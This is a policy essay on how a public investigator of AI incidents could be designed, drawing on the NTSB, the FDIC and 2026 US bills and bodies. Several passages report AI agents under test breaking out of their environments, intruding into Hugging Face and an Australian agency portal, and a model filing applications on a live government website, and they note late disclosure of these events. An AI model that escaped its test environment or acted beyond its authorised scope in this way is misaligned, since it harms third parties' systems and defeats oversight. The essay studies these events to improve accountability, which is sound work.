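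The quorum rule, which prevents the board from acting with fewer than three members, has become more important since the ruling. It stops a president from dismissing four members and leaving one loyal member to decide the cause of every major accident. It also gives the Senate leverage, because a board without enough confirmed members cannot vote. Congress could also require a larger majority for important decisions, which would give the minority party a say but make the board slower.

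Under the same rule, if a board of three lost one more member to dismissal, resignation or long illness, it could not vote on major accidents until the Senate confirmed somebody new. The staff might still be able to issue reports on smaller accidents, but the board members decide the cases that most often embarrass a government.

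## The AI bodies of 2026 and their legal and financial basis

In late 2026, no public body investigates AI accidents the way the NTSB investigates transport accidents. After a serious AI accident, the work would fall to organisations that test AI models, collect reports from the companies that build them, or advise a president or minister. Most of these began in 2023 or later. Of those in the table below, only the Super Intelligence Force was clearly created in response to a crisis. President Trump set it up in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers.

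| Body | What created it | Weekly work | Mandate | Money and likely defenders | Who can dismiss its head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Commerce Department decision, 2023 | Testing advanced models | Evaluates models, cannot order changes | $10 million a year; OpenAI has asked for more | Commerce secretary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement, 2026 | Little; meets about once a month | Advises the president, designs a reporting system | No known budget; the White House | President |
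| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision, 2023 | Testing models, research | Evaluates models, cannot order changes | About $80 million a year from a government department | Its department, under civil service rules |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, 2024; powers from the EU's AI Act | Supervising makers of general-purpose models | Can seek information and, through the Commission, fines | EU budget | European Commission, under staff rules |
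| California Office of Emergency Services | State statute; AI duty added in 2025 | Fires, floods and other emergencies | Receives AI incident reports; the attorney general enforces the law | State budget; local emergency services | Governor |
| New York's AI office | State statute, in force from January 2027 | Will review developers' filings | Will receive safety plans and incident reports | Part of a department that charges banks and insurers for their supervision | The state's financial regulator |

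Of the AI bodies of 2026, only those with a basis in statute can compel a company to do anything. None of the bodies has an income as secure as the FDIC's, though New York's office is part of a department that already charges the firms it supervises.

### The federal testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests advanced models for safety and dangerous abilities. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then gave it its current name. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards.

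Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé. The Chemical Safety Board, which the administration keeps trying to close, gets $14 million, and the NTSB's budget is about 14 times as large as the AI body's.

The centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been running the centre as well. At about the time of the firing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. By October the White House planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI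 testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the centre an "independent division" of the Commerce Department, but the centre has little to protect that independence. Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings the technology industry dislikes. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House pandemic office was even closer to the president and had a basis in statute, yet it stood empty for about a year.

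More worryingly, the centre suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems operate. In August, Congress began asking why. The centre cannot order anyone to do anything, so, like the NTSB, it gets much of its influence from what it publishes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That backing is useful, but OpenAI would lose much less if the centre closed than a small bank would lose without deposit insurance.

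The strongest reason to think the centre will have routine work is that companies keep releasing new models. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers for access to advanced systems up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. The request is voluntary, and the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the classified tests that determine which models the request covers, according to the news site SOFX. A developer could therefore withdraw, and the centre does not control the whole process even when developers take part.

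### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said he would model the Super Intelligence Force on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for artificial intelligence of any kind. Congress created the Space Force by statute in 2019 and funds it every year, but it did not vote to create the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced the new force's leaders on Truth Social, and the force works under existing legal authorities, as Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reported.

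All four leaders have other full-time jobs. Jay Clayton, the chair, is director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

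The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for answering questions about how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). By that count, its report is due on February 12, 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Michael is also building a system through which AI companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Somebody will have to run that system after February. Without it, the Force would resemble the Federal Coordinator of Transportation of the 1930s, whose office closed once it had given its advice.

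#### Reporting without a legal duty

The need for such a system was clear by October, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the form failed to load. The applications dated from May and August, and the department processed none of them. The government learned of them from Anthropic.

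The Force's leaders said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that they would not tolerate delay. Yet the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its charter proposes only to examine whether a legal duty to notify the government is needed. The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models, which are also voluntary.

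At a meeting in November, the Force turned from threats to incentives. Officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, because they thought fear of punishment discouraged reporting. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* attributes this to an unnamed official quoted by Bloomberg. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

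The idea partly resembles the law that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits, but that law is permanent. An agency that promises leniency can withdraw the promise after a year, and it cannot stop private lawsuits. Even the existing legal protection for companies that share information about cyber threats is temporary, because the 2015 act that provides it was due to expire in December 2026.

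Michael openly prefers this approach to legislation. On November 4 he promised to publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI companies. Without a framework that the public trusts, he said, Congress might write "a piece of regulation that could kill the industry", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. By that reasoning, the Force exists partly to make a statute unnecessary, so it would lack the protection that a statute gives.

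The Justice Department has its own task force, which is based on a departmental memorandum of October 13. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI across the department and is the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force can help prosecute someone who misuses a model, but it has no duty to explain an accident to the public.

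### Laws in Europe and the states

The UK AI Security Institute has much more money than its American counterpart but no stronger legal basis. Ministers founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a government could merge or close it without asking Parliament. It tests models with the cooperation of the companies that make them.

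The EU AI Office has a far stronger position. It is also part of a larger organisation, the European Commission, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its maker up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Makers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the office. The office checks whether companies complied with the act, so its work is closer to a regulator's than to the NTSB's.

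California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. California created no new agency to collect the reports, which may prove a sensible choice. The emergency office deals with fires and floods every year, so the state is unlikely to close it after a period with few AI incidents, though its staff may not know how to investigate a model.

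The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury from model theft, tampering or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The only other case is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody would have to fit that last description, and lawyers could dispute at length whether it did.

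New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and puts an AI office in the Department of Financial Services. The department covers its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises, much as the FDIC charges banks, so it would know how to charge AI developers.

Federal officials could still weaken these state laws. The Justice Department's new task force absorbs a January 2026 task force set up to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also override them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would displace only state laws less strict than its own rules. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors.

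The bill's chances improved in November, when Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, Democrats would still need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override the veto.

In an executive order of September 29, Trump also told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and gave his science adviser until late November to propose a new statutory definition. The order changes no law by itself, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. But if Congress adopted a narrower or broader definition, existing AI laws could cover different products.

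### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

No public body had the job of finding out what had happened and telling the public. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no members, the Super Intelligence Force did not exist yet, and the EU's enforcement powers were weeks away. The FBI can treat a break-in as a crime, but its task is to find someone to charge. The first detailed accounts therefore came from OpenAI and two private nonprofits: METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control.

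All three published their reports on August 26, about six weeks after the break-in, whereas the NTSB took a year to vote on the cause of the Washington collision. METR also had skills that few public bodies can match.

The arrangement's weakness was access to evidence. Hugging Face had the records of its own systems. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning, the design of the test and its staff's internal discussions. METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them. They had no legal power to demand the rest, question employees under oath or check that the records were complete.

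OpenAI also decided what its own report would cover. METR, which described its work as a brief independent investigation, studied the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. An NTSB team would also have asked about the organisation, including who approved the test, whether anyone had warned of the danger, and whether managers were in a hurry. Outsiders can ask such questions too, but a company has little reason to hand over the emails that would answer them.

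Under the NTSB's procedure, OpenAI would have been a party to the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, with no say in deciding the cause. The NTSB can also subpoena records and witnesses. After the break-in, nobody had a duty to publish the underlying evidence in a docket like the NTSB's, and OpenAI had no duty to answer anyone's recommendations by a fixed date.

#### The inquiries that followed

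In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the break-in. A Senate committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, but nobody has to comply with a single senator's letter. Such inquiries also depend on elections. Democrats take over the Senate's committees in January 2027 and have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They may press harder than Hawley could, or lose interest in July's break-in when there are newer ones to investigate.

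The Federal Trade Commission can also demand documents. Days after Trump and the AI companies signed their accord in September, the commission took steps toward legal action over the safety of AI products, according to Shorouk News. But it enforces consumer protection law, and a company facing a lawsuit has good reason to say as little as possible.

Relying on companies to come forward has not worked well either. After the break-in, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further cases of agents escaping their tests, often weeks or months late. CNA reports that some of these disclosures came only after independent researchers had found out. A new caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and inform Congress, but it will have no more power to compel answers than METR had.

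### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the administration's main attempt to have outsiders check AI companies. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on September 29, 2026. Microsoft and Amazon were not included. The companies promised to use outside auditors and internal controls and to meet regularly to agree on good practice, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". Clayton and Cairncross lead the working group on the accord, and Clayton has said that more companies may join.

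On December 3 the companies and the administration agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors could therefore start a month before they have agreed standards to check against.

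The auditors will be able to see what outsiders cannot, and regular visits might catch a weak control before an agent gets through it. But each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who finds too much may lose a client. Banks pay for the FDIC's examiners through their assessments but cannot choose or replace them. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, and in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, Congress set up a board to oversee those who audit public companies. The AI auditors have no such overseer, and the dates agreed in December do not include one for publishing their findings.

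Unlike an investigator, an auditor also only checks whether a company followed its standards. If agents escape even though the company met every standard, an investigator has to work out why the standards were wrong, and the companies that wrote them may not be the best judges of that.

The accord could still acquire some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court hearing a negligence case might then ask why a developer had no outside auditor. The Federal Trade Commission can also treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. Whether it would do so here is uncertain, because its chairman helps lead the task force negotiating the accord's details with the companies, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss him at will.

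## Which features an AI crisis body could copy

Proposals for a public investigator of AI failures go back at least to 2016, when the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman cited a recent fatal crash of a driverless car as a warning. *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (Shneiderman, 2016) pointed to similar dangers in finance, health care and other services that rely on algorithms. His National Algorithm Safety Board would review how important programs work, investigate their failures and publish its findings, according to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated*. His lecture slides, *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), also list subpoena power and the power to enforce recommendations. The NTSB can issue subpoenas but cannot enforce its recommendations, so a board with both powers would be closer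 to a regulator than the NTSB is. In a later essay, which Maryland Today summarised, he named the NTSB as the model to follow.

After the break-ins of 2026, members of Congress put similar ideas into bills. Senator Markey's bill comes closest to the NTSB. Its Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. Its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board could subpoena witnesses, but it could not regulate companies or assign legal fault. The House bill by Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres would put a similar board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, a majority of members would have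 to vote for each investigation, and the board would publish its criteria for choosing cases.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a different kind of board in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The secretary of commerce would set it up inside NIST, the government's measurement agency, to design tests for dangerous AI abilities and write good-practice guidance for developers. The board's listed duties do not include investigating incidents, although NIST would run a database of incidents that companies and researchers report voluntarily.

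Other bills would require developers to disclose information. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced by Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give developers of the most capable models seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Reports and audits would give an investigator cases to work on, but someone would still have to find the causes.

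Two proposals go well beyond investigation. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers decide in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The agency would contain the incident and then strengthen defences against the next one. It could act faster than an investigator, but it would be badly placed to judge whether its own response was part of what went wrong. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until guidelines are in place, according to the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Like the National Recovery Administration, the department would have a broad mandate and probably many enemies.

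### A statute with a trial period

Congress could establish an AI board by law, but the politics are difficult. The sponsors of these bills will probably have to start again in the new Congress. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* on December 2 that House Democrats want to investigate AI companies and write new safeguards, while Republicans complain that the government does not enforce existing laws. Any bill will need either President Trump's consent or many Republican votes, and Luttrell's bill suggests that at least some Republicans would accept a board that investigates without regulating.

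Starting with a temporary body, as the FDIC did with its temporary fund, might win over people who are unsure. A law on AI incidents could open an interim board at once and schedule a permanent one for three years later, unless Congress replaced it with something better. If Congress did nothing, the board would continue, as deposit insurance would have.

A trial can also go badly for reasons that have little to do with the design. An AI board might have no important case in its first three years, or the company covered in its first report might dispute everything in it. Congress would learn more from the trial if it decided beforehand what to assess, such as how quickly the board finished its cases and whether developers acted on its advice.

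The statute would also have to protect the board's ability to work. Warner's bill gives the commerce secretary 90 days to set up the new board, but it puts the board under the law on federal advisory committees. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security removed every member of its advisory committees in one day. Permanent staff would be harder to remove all at once, and they could keep working while the members' seats were empty.

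The choice of host agency matters too. Democratic lawmakers say that nearly 1,000 CISA employees, about a third of its workforce, have been "fired, sidelined, or pushed out" since January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. The lawmakers are critics of the administration and may be overstating the loss, but even a smaller one would handicap a new board that depended on CISA for its experts.

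### Are there enough incidents?

Nobody knows how many AI incidents happen in an average week, partly because there is no agreement on what to count. Two public databases accept reports from anyone, so a rise in their counts could mean more incidents or just more people reporting them. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and the AIAAIC database, which also covers controversies, held 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The NTSB recorded 1,156 accidents in 2025 alone. The database figures are old and may badly understate the problem, since companies have no incentive to report. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) adds that the two databases use different definitions and reporting mechanisms.

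A legal duty to report would settle the matter by defining an incident. Moran's broad definition covers models that try to evade human oversight or resist being shut down, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and abilities that could help someone attack critical infrastructure. A developer can discover such an ability in an ordinary test, so new models would generate reports even in a year without accidents or break-ins. A crisis body needs those reports to stay busy between crises. But many of them would describe only what a model could do, and investigators might spend their time on paperwork about harms that never occurred.

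Near misses are another source of cases. Markey's bill would set up a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Anonymity may be hard to preserve for the largest AI developers, because there are so few of them that a description of the model or the test could identify the company.

The rule for opening cases probably matters as much as the number of reports. The NTSB must take most of its cases. A board that votes on each investigation, as in Luttrell's bill, can save its effort for serious incidents, but it can also decide to do very little.

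Testing could easily fill the quiet periods, because there will be new models to test as long as companies keep releasing them. The House Science Committee (2026) has published a version of H.R. 9363 that includes a process for companies to have their models evaluated under voluntary agreements. Warner's bill would go further and require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for violations.

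But if the body that tested a model also investigated its failures, it would have to ask whether its own test had missed something. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, treats the separation of airlines, regulators and investigators as essential, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. That may be too strong, since the Civil Aeronautics Board combined rule-making with investigation and still criticised government employees. An AI crisis body could still easily avoid the conflict, because a federal testing centre already exists and another House Science Committee text would establish an AI centre by statute.

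An investigator could have steadier work of its own by following up old cases. It could check whether companies had carried out its recommendations, and recreate the conditions of past incidents on each new model to see whether the same failures recurred. This would keep staff in practice with the tools they need after a disaster. The work would overlap a little with testing, but the investigator would be checking for known failures, not approving the model for release.

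### Finding causes when the company holds the evidence

After an air crash, NTSB investigators can take the flight recorders and examine the wreckage. Most of the evidence of an AI incident is on the developer's computers. It includes the model's weights, the instructions it received, the log of what it did, and the messages in which employees planned the test. The developer may also want to change or withdraw the model immediately, and would usually be right to, but the version that caused the incident could be lost if nobody keeps a copy.

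A law could require developers to seal a copy before they change anything. Warner's bill already has a usable list for its pre-release tests. The list covers the weights, configuration files, runtimes and software libraries needed to operate the model. An investigator would also want the logs and internal messages.

A duty to preserve logs that begins only when a company discovers an incident might come too late. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June 2026, but the company did not learn of it until August. According to a BBC report that Johnson cites, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI did not tell his government until September 10, when it emailed a general inbox. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, the record of such a breach is gone before anyone looks for it. Developers would need to keep logs for a fixed period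 whether or not anything seemed wrong. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, recommends that policymakers look into existing data retention rules for purposes like this.

If the evidence survives, AI investigators can do something that air crash investigators cannot, which is to run the same model again in the same situation. They would have to do it many times, because a model can respond differently to identical instructions. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment in 1 percent of runs. The chance of seeing this at least once in n independent runs is

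1 − 0.99^n,

which is only about 10 percent for 10 runs but 95 percent for 300. Investigators could then remove one suspected cause at a time, such as an ambiguous instruction, and see whether the rate fell. They could not recreate everything, since live websites and other people's computers change from day to day.

A ban on assigning blame may not be enough to make AI companies cooperate. Markey's and Luttrell's bills both include one. *Beyond Training* also reports an argument by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis that the EU could improve incident reporting under its AI Act by copying aviation, with independent investigators and a separation between reporting and liability. These proposals rest on an analogy with aviation, which is weakened by how responsibility can be concentrated in AI. Several organisations contributed to the Washington collision, but when a test goes wrong at an AI company,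 the same company may have trained the model, designed the test and built the barrier that failed. An honest account of the cause would then implicate that company. The law can keep the account out of a lawsuit, but customers and investors will still read it.

So the promise of no blame probably has to come with the power to compel evidence. AI companies now set the scope, terms and timing of the access they give to outside evaluators such as METR. At a congressional hearing on the cyber board in January 2024, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council disagreed with another witness, arguing for subpoenas because companies in complex investigations may have profits to protect, according to The Washington Times (2024). The NTSB's kind of mandate carries over fairly well if the AI board can issue subpoenas and companies have a duty to preserve evidence, since the board would otherwise see only what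 the company chose to hand over.

The mandate also has to cover the right incidents. Johnson describes Markey's board as reviewing hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov describes a wider scope that includes other systems, "particularly those supporting critical infrastructure". Under Johnson's description, the board might have lacked authority to review the break-in at Hugging Face, a private company.

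### Who would fight for it

The groups most likely to defend an AI board want something stronger than an investigator. On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Their letter does not mention an investigation board. These groups are organised and can reach legislators, but they would lose nothing definite if such a board closed. They might also stop supporting it if they came to see it as a substitute for regulation.

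Public worry is growing, and PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* described voter anxiety as one reason for the flow of bills. This anxiety helps to create a crisis body, but it helps less in a budget fight six years later, when voters may be anxious about something else.

Victims would have a better reason to care, but they are scattered. Hugging Face and an Australian government agency have no association in common, and each may suffer only one such break-in. Congress faced a similar problem with the relatives of people killed in air crashes, and in 1996 it gave them specific rights. A law on AI incidents could entitle every affected organisation to prompt notice, the evidence about its own systems, and a briefing before the press gets one. Banks, hospitals and software companies would then lose something if the board closed, and their existing trade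 associations could tell Congress so, though it is uncertain whether they would.

Employees of AI companies might also become allies. Several have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, according to the Associated Press. But employees need protection to bring evidence to a board. The FRONTIER Act left out the whistleblower provisions of an earlier draft, although it would create a confidential channel for incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the omission odd.

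AI developers have a mixed interest in such a body. A credible investigator could reassure the public after an incident, as the NTSB does for airlines, and a careful company would benefit if a careless one had to explain itself. But each of the few dominant companies can also expect to be investigated before long. Offending one of them would be riskier for the investigator than offending one firm in an industry of thousands, because that company could make up a large part of the industry.

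The constituency is therefore the hardest feature to copy, at least at the start, but it may not be essential. The Chemical Safety Board has moderate support and a very small budget, and it has survived repeated attempts to defund it.

### What independence is left

Congress could still let the president dismiss members of an AI board only for neglect or misconduct, but the courts might not enforce that limit. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court left an exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" (quoted in National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*, 2026). A board that only investigated and reported would have a better claim to this exception than the NTSB, which also hears licence appeals, but giving the board subpoena power would weaken its claim.

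In a discouraging early decision, a federal judge in Washington ended a suit by a former NTSB member who said that Trump removed him because he is Black. The judge cited *Slaughter*, according to *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (Hoff, 2026). The case was about discrimination, so it may not settle how much executive power an investigator has. Still, anyone designing a board now should assume that the president can dismiss its members.

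Party-balance requirements have weakened somewhat for the same reason. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) says that the ruling effectively ends the requirement for a bipartisan Federal Trade Commission. The law can still limit how many seats one party holds, but a president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Congress could respond by requiring at least one member from each party for a quorum. That would make a one-sided finding harder to produce, but it would also let a president prevent any finding just by emptying the other party's seats, because the board could not vote without a quorum.

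Protecting the release of evidence may be safer than protecting board members from dismissal. A law could oblige the staff to publish the factual record of each case within, say, six months, even if the board had not voted on the cause. Dismissing members would then delay the conclusions without hiding the facts. The federal testing centre had no such duty when it stopped publishing some of its safety reports in 2026.

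Congress could also put the board in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress and whose head the president cannot dismiss. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, but a board that investigates and recommends would not need to. But the board would depend on whichever party controlled Congress, which is why the Office of Technology Assessment closed.

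Independence from the rest of government is easier to arrange. Markey's board would coordinate with the secretary of commerce while examining gaps in federal oversight. The centre that tests models is part of the Commerce Department, so the board could end up criticising the department it worked with, as the NTSB did in its first seven years. A separate budget and staff would mostly solve that problem.

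Independence from the developers is harder to copy because they employ so many of the experts. The Washington Times expected conflicts of interest on the cyber board to be hard to eliminate, since specialists move between government and industry. Warner's bill would reserve board seats for developer-affiliated experts, who would have to disclose their interests and withdraw from some votes. The NTSB's party system is safer because companies' experts get no vote on the cause of an accident.

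### A levy on large developers

Money of its own would protect an AI board from the annual budget, and the sums involved are small for the industry. Take a board the size of the NTSB, with about 400 employees and a budget of about $140 million, the amount that agency received for 2024. That comes to $350,000 per employee, a figure that includes travel, laboratories and everything else. Suppose a levy falls on large developers that report a combined revenue of $100 billion a year from AI. The rate would be

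$140,000,000 ÷ $100,000,000,000 = 0.0014,

or 0.14 percent. A developer with revenue of $30 billion would pay $42 million.

| Combined reported revenue | Levy needed for $140 million |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.28% |
| $100 billion | 0.14% |
| $200 billion | 0.07% |

The revenue in this example is an assumption. Private companies do not have to publish audited accounts, and press figures for their revenue are often one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Large public companies do, but they may earn money from AI through advertising or cloud computing without listing it separately. The law would have to define AI revenue and require an audited statement of it. Even so, the levy stays well below 1 percent on any of these assumptions.

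A board of that size would probably be too big at first. The NTSB had nearly 1,250 open cases in March 2026, most of them minor. An AI board of the same size with a tenth as many cases, about 125, could spend over a million dollars a year on each. A board with 40 employees and a $14 million budget, close to the size of the Chemical Safety Board, would cost the same developers 0.014 percent of revenue, and it could grow if it got more cases.

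The difficulty is that only a few companies would pay, whereas more than 4,000 institutions share the cost of the FDIC. If one developer had 40 percent of the AI revenue, it would owe $56 million of the board's $140 million budget, enough to pay for 160 of the 400 employees. The developer would certainly use this to press the board and Congress for what it wanted.

An AI crisis body funded by a levy on developers could be weakened as the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) was. FSLIC's members funded it, but used their influence to keep it too short of money to close the worst of them. AI developers could press for a lower levy in the name of efficiency, and a company that expected an investigation would have the most to gain. Developers could also argue that paying the levy should give them a seat on the board.

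Congress can make this harder by setting the rate with a formula, having the Treasury collect the money, and giving the payers no say in appointments. The rate should depend on a company's size, not on how many incidents it reports, because a charge for each report would discourage reporting. These measures would not have been enough in the savings and loan crisis, because the industry exerted its influence mainly through Congress, which can change any formula. A levy removes the annual vote on the money, but companies can still lobby Congress.

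A reserve would also protect the body if AI revenue fell sharply. At a rate of 0.2 percent, the example levy raises $200 million a year, $60 million more than the body spends. That surplus would build a reserve of $140 million in two years and four months. If AI revenue then halved, the levy would raise $100 million a year, and the reserve could cover the $40 million annual shortfall for three and a half years.

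*Signals in the Noise* recommends independent, non-industry funding for monitoring AI. Voluntary contributions from developers would not meet that standard. It is less clear whether a compulsory levy would, because the industry provides the money but doesn't decide whether to give it. General taxation would meet the standard more clearly, but the board would then face a yearly vote and the risk of shutdowns, like the NTSB. A levy also wouldn't stop a board's own leaders from refusing the money, as the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once did when he declined to draw the bureau's funding.

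### The case for a temporary body

A durable AI body could outlast its usefulness. In 2016, Shneiderman worried about driverless cars and faulty or biased algorithms. Ten years later, the bills in Congress are about agents that break into other people's computers. If Congress had designed a board for the earlier problems and written the details into law, the board might now have the wrong experts and no authority over the incidents that matter. A board designed for the hacks of 2026 could have the same problem if the next disaster involves a biological weapon or a financial market.

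There is also no established design to make permanent. *Beyond Training* compares AI with three older fields of governance and concludes that the institutional question is "genuinely open". It also cites the researcher Vermeer, who found partial lessons but no complete template in the history of nuclear power, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. A body with a five-year life and an independent review in the fourth year would let Congress correct its mistakes. The Resolution Trust Corporation, a temporary agency, did a large job and closed on time, whereas the Interstate Commerce Commission lingered long after much of its work had gone.

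The Resolution Trust Corporation had a fixed number of failed thrifts, though, while AI incidents will keep happening. A five-year life is also short for an investigator. The NTSB took a year to find the cause of the Washington collision, and the aviation recommendations that Roggow studied took an average of 3.8 years to close. If an AI board worked at that pace, a case opened at the end of its second year would not be settled until late in its seventh. A company under investigation could stall until the board expired, and good investigators would start looking for other jobs well before then. The review would also come at the start of the period when American agencies have been at greatest risk of closure, between about their fifth and twelfth years, when memories of the founding crisis have faded.

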